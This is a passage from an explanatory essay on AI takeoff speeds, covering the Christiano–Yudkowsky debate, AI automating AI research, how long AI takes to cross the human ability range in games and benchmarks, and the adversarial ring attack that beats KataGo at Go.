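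Christiano's argument also depends on companies competing over the abilities that turn out to matter. If an ability is nearly worthless until it is complete, companies have little reason to build intermediate versions, and progress could jump even in a crowded industry. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence was like this and compared it to a nuclear bomb, which either works or doesn't. He also objected that a measure can improve smoothly while the abilities people care about change suddenly. A language model's score at predicting text may improve steadily for years, but nobody can tell from the score when the model will be able to design a weapon. Christiano answered that he would predict gradual change in any measurable effect Yudkowsky chose, such as money earned or jobs done.

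Alexander wrote that AlphaGo "really was a discontinuous improvement on previous Go engines". He gave no figures, but the four-year lead on a single machine supports his claim. On general AI he mostly sided with Christiano. He argued that after a thousand miles of gentle slope, even with a few smaller cliffs along the way, you need specific evidence to predict a huge cliff just out of sight.

He announced the winner among readers' opinions as "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". After the debate, Metaculus gave Christiano's version of takeoff a 69% chance, down about 4%. A reader survey fits the verdict less well, because the median answer ended on Yudkowsky's side, moving from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 for Christiano to 9 for Yudkowsky.

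Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually bet on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by about 2025. Yudkowsky thought this slightly more likely than Christiano did. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, but since both men had thought it unlikely, the result is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's.

### AI that does AI research

In the same 2022 post, Alexander considered whether AI research by AI could cause a jump by itself. Yudkowsky compared this process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.999 more on average, one neutron leads to about a thousand in total and the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it can grow without limit. A tiny improvement in an AI's ability to improve itself might make a similar difference.

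Alexander found the nuclear comparison confusing, because an AI's discoveries don't decay as neutrons do, so even a weak AI could keep improving itself slowly. He preferred Christiano's picture, in which AI does a growing share of the research. Codex, an early OpenAI system for writing code, was already making programmers a little faster. Before AI can do without human researchers, it will need only a tiny amount of their time for each breakthrough, so no longer needing them at all should make little difference.

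Alexander's main argument for speed became that AI would accelerate AI research, in place of the comparison with Go. This developed the idea behind his 2016 breakthrough series, but progress could now speed up well before AI did all the work. Davidson's three-year forecast, which Alexander discussed in "Davidson on Takeoff Speeds" (2023), came from a model in which AI automates more and more of AI research. In 2025 Alexander helped Daniel Kokotajlo and others write "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then research at a leading company and reaches superintelligence within about a year. In "My Takeaways from AI 2027", he responded to the objection that a shortage of chips would hold the process back. He argued that smarter researchers can get more out of the same chips, and that better algorithms had already produced about half of recent progress.

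Alexander's own dates are more cautious than the scenario's. Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, defined AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thought AI was in a sense already smart enough, since it could answer quantum physics questions, but was still too easily confused and too poor at acting on its own.

Christiano has become more worried about the near term. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (November 2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. If the world economy doubled in a single year soon after superintelligence arrived, there would not have been time for the four-year doubling he expected to come first.

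Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. He debated Kokotajlo later that month in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and data, and each improvement speeds up the next. This might compress ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not within three years. He expected AI to fully automate AI research, most likely in 2027, and then to quickly overcome its remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do.

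Erdil put the chance at 10–20%. He did not think there was enough evidence that the feedback would continue through many orders of magnitude. His median date for full automation was 2040. He expected that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, and robots would be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

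## How wide the range of human ability is

How long AI takes to pass people depends partly on how widely human ability varies. During the match against Lee, Yudkowsky argued that human-level competence is "a small and undistinguished region" of possible skill, so an AI is nearly always far below people or far above them. He expected AI to cross this region faster as its methods improved and as more unused computing power was available for the next good idea to use. By his account, Go programs had been about as good as the best humans for "a week in late January" 2016.

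Before the match, he also said that a 3–2 score would surprise him most, because DeepMind had fixed the date in advance and it would be a coincidence if AlphaGo was about as strong as Lee on that date. AlphaGo won 4–1, but this is weak evidence for his reasoning, because two equal players would often produce a score that lopsided.

### Crossing times in games

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts looked at how long programs had taken to cross the range of human ability. For each task they estimated when programs reached the level of a human beginner and when they passed the best humans.

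| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |

Grace explained the chess dates in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The first comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who rated a 1957 program at about 800 Elo, a beginner's level, without giving a source. The second is the year Rybka reached 2,902 on a Swedish list of chess computers, when the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2,851. Those ratings come from different lists, so the 51-point gap is weak evidence that Rybka was stronger. But programs had gained about 43 points a year since 1957, so even a 200-point mismatch between the lists would shift the end date by less than five years. Ending the count with Deep Blue's win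 over Kasparov in 1997 would still give a range of 40 years.

The Go dates are less certain at both ends. Grace relied on guesses for the early years and had to infer the end date, because three wins against Ke Jie do not prove that AlphaGo was the stronger player overall. She noted that AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat Ke. She reasoned that if the older version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, AlphaGo Zero would win more than half of its games against him. This assumes that results against one opponent predict results against another, and later experiments showed that this assumption can fail badly in Go.

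AI crossed the human range faster in other tasks. It took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), and only three years to go from untrained to trained human level at classifying images (AI Impacts, 2020). The draughts figure, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), relies mostly on Wikipedia, whose accounts disagree in places.

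The long crossing times therefore come mainly from board games. An earlier AI Impacts page, *The range of human intelligence*, acknowledged this bias and also looked for wide human ranges outside AI. For example, in one Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100.

### Alexander changes his mind

Alexander responded to Grace's evidence in August 2017, in the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He quoted the Go passage from his FAQ as an example of why he had believed that AI would cross the human range quickly. He wrote that Grace "takes a broader perspective and finds the opposite", and called her evidence "overall very convincing". He also wrote that AlphaGo was a big leap, but that Go programs had improved fairly gradually before it.

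Alexander still found it hard to give up Yudkowsky's intuition that a mouse is much further from an average person in intelligence than an average person is from Einstein. He considered several ways to reconcile this with Grace's data.

Grace's own explanation for the wide range was harmful mutations. New ones appear in every generation and natural selection takes time to remove them, so everybody carries some. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Two people can therefore have nearly the same brain design and very different abilities.

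Alexander objected that this explains why people differ but not why the difference should be large compared with the gap between people and mice. But Grace concluded only that we should expect people to vary whether or not intelligence is hard to improve, so the variation is little evidence of how fast AI will progress. This weakens Yudkowsky's inference from the similarity of human brains, but it is not a reason to expect AI to cross the human range slowly.

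Another possibility is that human brains are badly suited to tasks like chess. Alexander imagined a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked to run only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is extremely slow despite the fast computer. Weak chess players may use their brains in a similarly roundabout way, while strong players have learned to use more of the brain's natural ability to recognise patterns. If so, the worst humans would play almost as badly as possible, and programs that matched them would still have nearly the whole range of ability ahead of them.

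If so, AI should cross the human range quickly at tasks that brains evolved to do. Alexander thought driving was a counterexample. It depends on recognising objects and coordinating movements, yet self-driving cars had seemed stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

Driverless cars have improved since then, but unevenly. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune reported this in "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (November 2026), along with the news that California had barred Waymo from freeways that month. Several of its cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted,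 and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

Nine years after Alexander's post, these cars are much safer than the average driver but still make mistakes that few competent adults would. This fits his next explanation, that AI spends little time at human level on any one skill. In his account, AI is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and its average performance falls in the human range. In 2017 he thought self-driving cars already had better reflexes than people but coped worse with ice or animals on the road.

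Alexander was sure this happened, but was surprised that the average would land within the human range so often. A commenter, alexsloat, gave a partial explanation, which was that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance, so nobody holds one in compiling spreadsheets.

### Uneven skill in Go

Lee's win in game four was an early sign that a Go program's ability could also be uneven. Afterwards, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". He called the period when people can still exploit such flaws the "Kasparov Window" and noted that chess programs had left it years earlier.

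Go programs were still within the range of human ability eight years later. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. The opponent learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and used that copy's network to predict its replies.

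An adversarial program won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 search steps per move, a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than any human. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The opponent wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Apart from this trick, the opponent plays badly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones.

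No single rating can describe these results. By the Elo formula, a 97% score means that the opponent is about 600 points stronger than KataGo, yet amateurs beat that opponent and KataGo beats professionals. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* raises the same problem for intelligence in general, because plotting the growth of intelligence over time makes sense only if we can rank intelligences on a single line.

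KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. KataGo learned to beat the original opponent, but the opponent, after further training, won 47% of its games at 4,096 search steps per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new opponents against each. The results below all use 65,536 search steps per move.

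| Defence | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from hand-made ring positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against ever newer opponents | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. Another opponent, trained against the nine-round version, won 81% of its games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. But every defence failed against some new version of the ring attack, although human players find all the versions easy to handle. The vision transformer result suggests that KataGo's type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never learn to exploit its own blind spots.

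Researchers found this weakness by deliberately searching for it, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it in the three years that players had been using KataGo. Alexander's third explanation is right at least about Go. In ordinary games, 2017 is still a reasonable date for when programs passed the best humans, but in May 2024 the best open program was still worse than an amateur at judging these rings.

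### If the human range is vast

Alexander's last explanation was that the human range really is enormous. He imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that starts at zero and gains four points a year reaches the chimp's level after five years and Einstein's after fifty. It spends 37.5 of those years between the village idiot and Einstein.

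This fits Grace's data well. Alexander's main objection was a feeling of "that can't possibly be true, can it?" He looked for evidence in the encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (five times, against three), but the step from chimp to human is larger as a difference (5 points, against 2).

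Chess ratings have the same ambiguity. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that converting Elo ratings to an exponential scale doesn't change any prediction about who wins. Grace gives 800 for a beginner, 2,882 for the highest human rating and 3,558 for the best program in 2020. The human range covers 75% of the distance from the beginner to that program on the Elo scale, but about 2% on the exponential scale. Felten preferred Elo because chess organisations already used it to divide human players into evenly spaced classes.

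Crossing times avoid this problem, since the dates are the same on any scale. But they depend on the speed of progress as well as the width of the range, and the decades-long crossings Grace found reflect how fast people were improving game programs at the time. Brundage's figures for AlphaGo suggest that more hardware and researchers can increase that speed a great deal.

Alexander thought a vast range would be good news in one way, because AI improving at a steady pace would need a long time to cross it in areas such as common sense and scientific planning. The bad news was that evolution would have produced this range very quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which was hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. He noted that AI wasn't this easy to scale in 2017, since better chess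 programs and self-driving cars still took a lot of work, but thought it might become so after reaching some critical level.

### Crossing times since 2017

To measure a crossing time, researchers need results from both weak and strong people on the same task, but they often have only one or the other. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an attempt to answer AI Impacts' question for more tasks, changed its focus partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts.

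Several of the best-known measures of AI progress don't include a range of human ability. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes one of them, which is the length of the tasks an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take human professionals. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is different from going from the level of a weak professional to that of a strong one. Waymo's crash figures have a similar limitation, because they compare its cars with the average for human drivers, and injury crashes are too rare to identify the best driver.

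The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika et al. introduced the test in "Remote Labor Index" (October 2025). Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026). This is very fast progress, but the score doesn't place the agent on a range from poor freelancer to excellent one, because an agent could get 41.3% by doing excellent work on two projects in five and useless work on the rest.

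The International Mathematical Olympiad ranks people, though only very good ones. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AI systems reached gold a year later. In July 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores (AFP, "AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest", July 2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores (NDTV, "AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly", July 2026). AI went from just below gold to the top of the scale in two years. Like Alexander's six months in Go, this rise covers only the upper end of human ability.

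The broadest recent estimate comes from General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*. The paper starts from a statistical method that puts AI models and tests on one scale, and adds groups of people as if they were models.

| Human group | Score | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
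| Expert in the field | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

By this estimate, AI needs a little under five years to go from average to top human performance on technical and scientific tests. The gap from expert to top performer is as large as the gap from average human to expert, which suggests that ability varies widely at the top.

The human data are very thin, however. The top level rests on two scores, one from a leading player of a geography game and one from a mathematician with three Olympiad gold medals. The researchers also left out eight of 38 tests because they were easy for people and hard for AI. With those tests included, the average human ranked above the experts, so the human levels appear in the right order only after removing much of what AI is bad at.

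The forecast for top performers may also be too late. One of the two hardest tests was FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Teams totalling about 40 strong undergraduates and specialists had together solved 35% in four and a half hours. AI models reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd (October 2026) in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it".

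Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein, but said that AI had still crossed it in less than 7% of its 75-year history, or about five years. That is far longer than the week he estimated for Go programs in 2016, but far shorter than the decades Grace found for board games.
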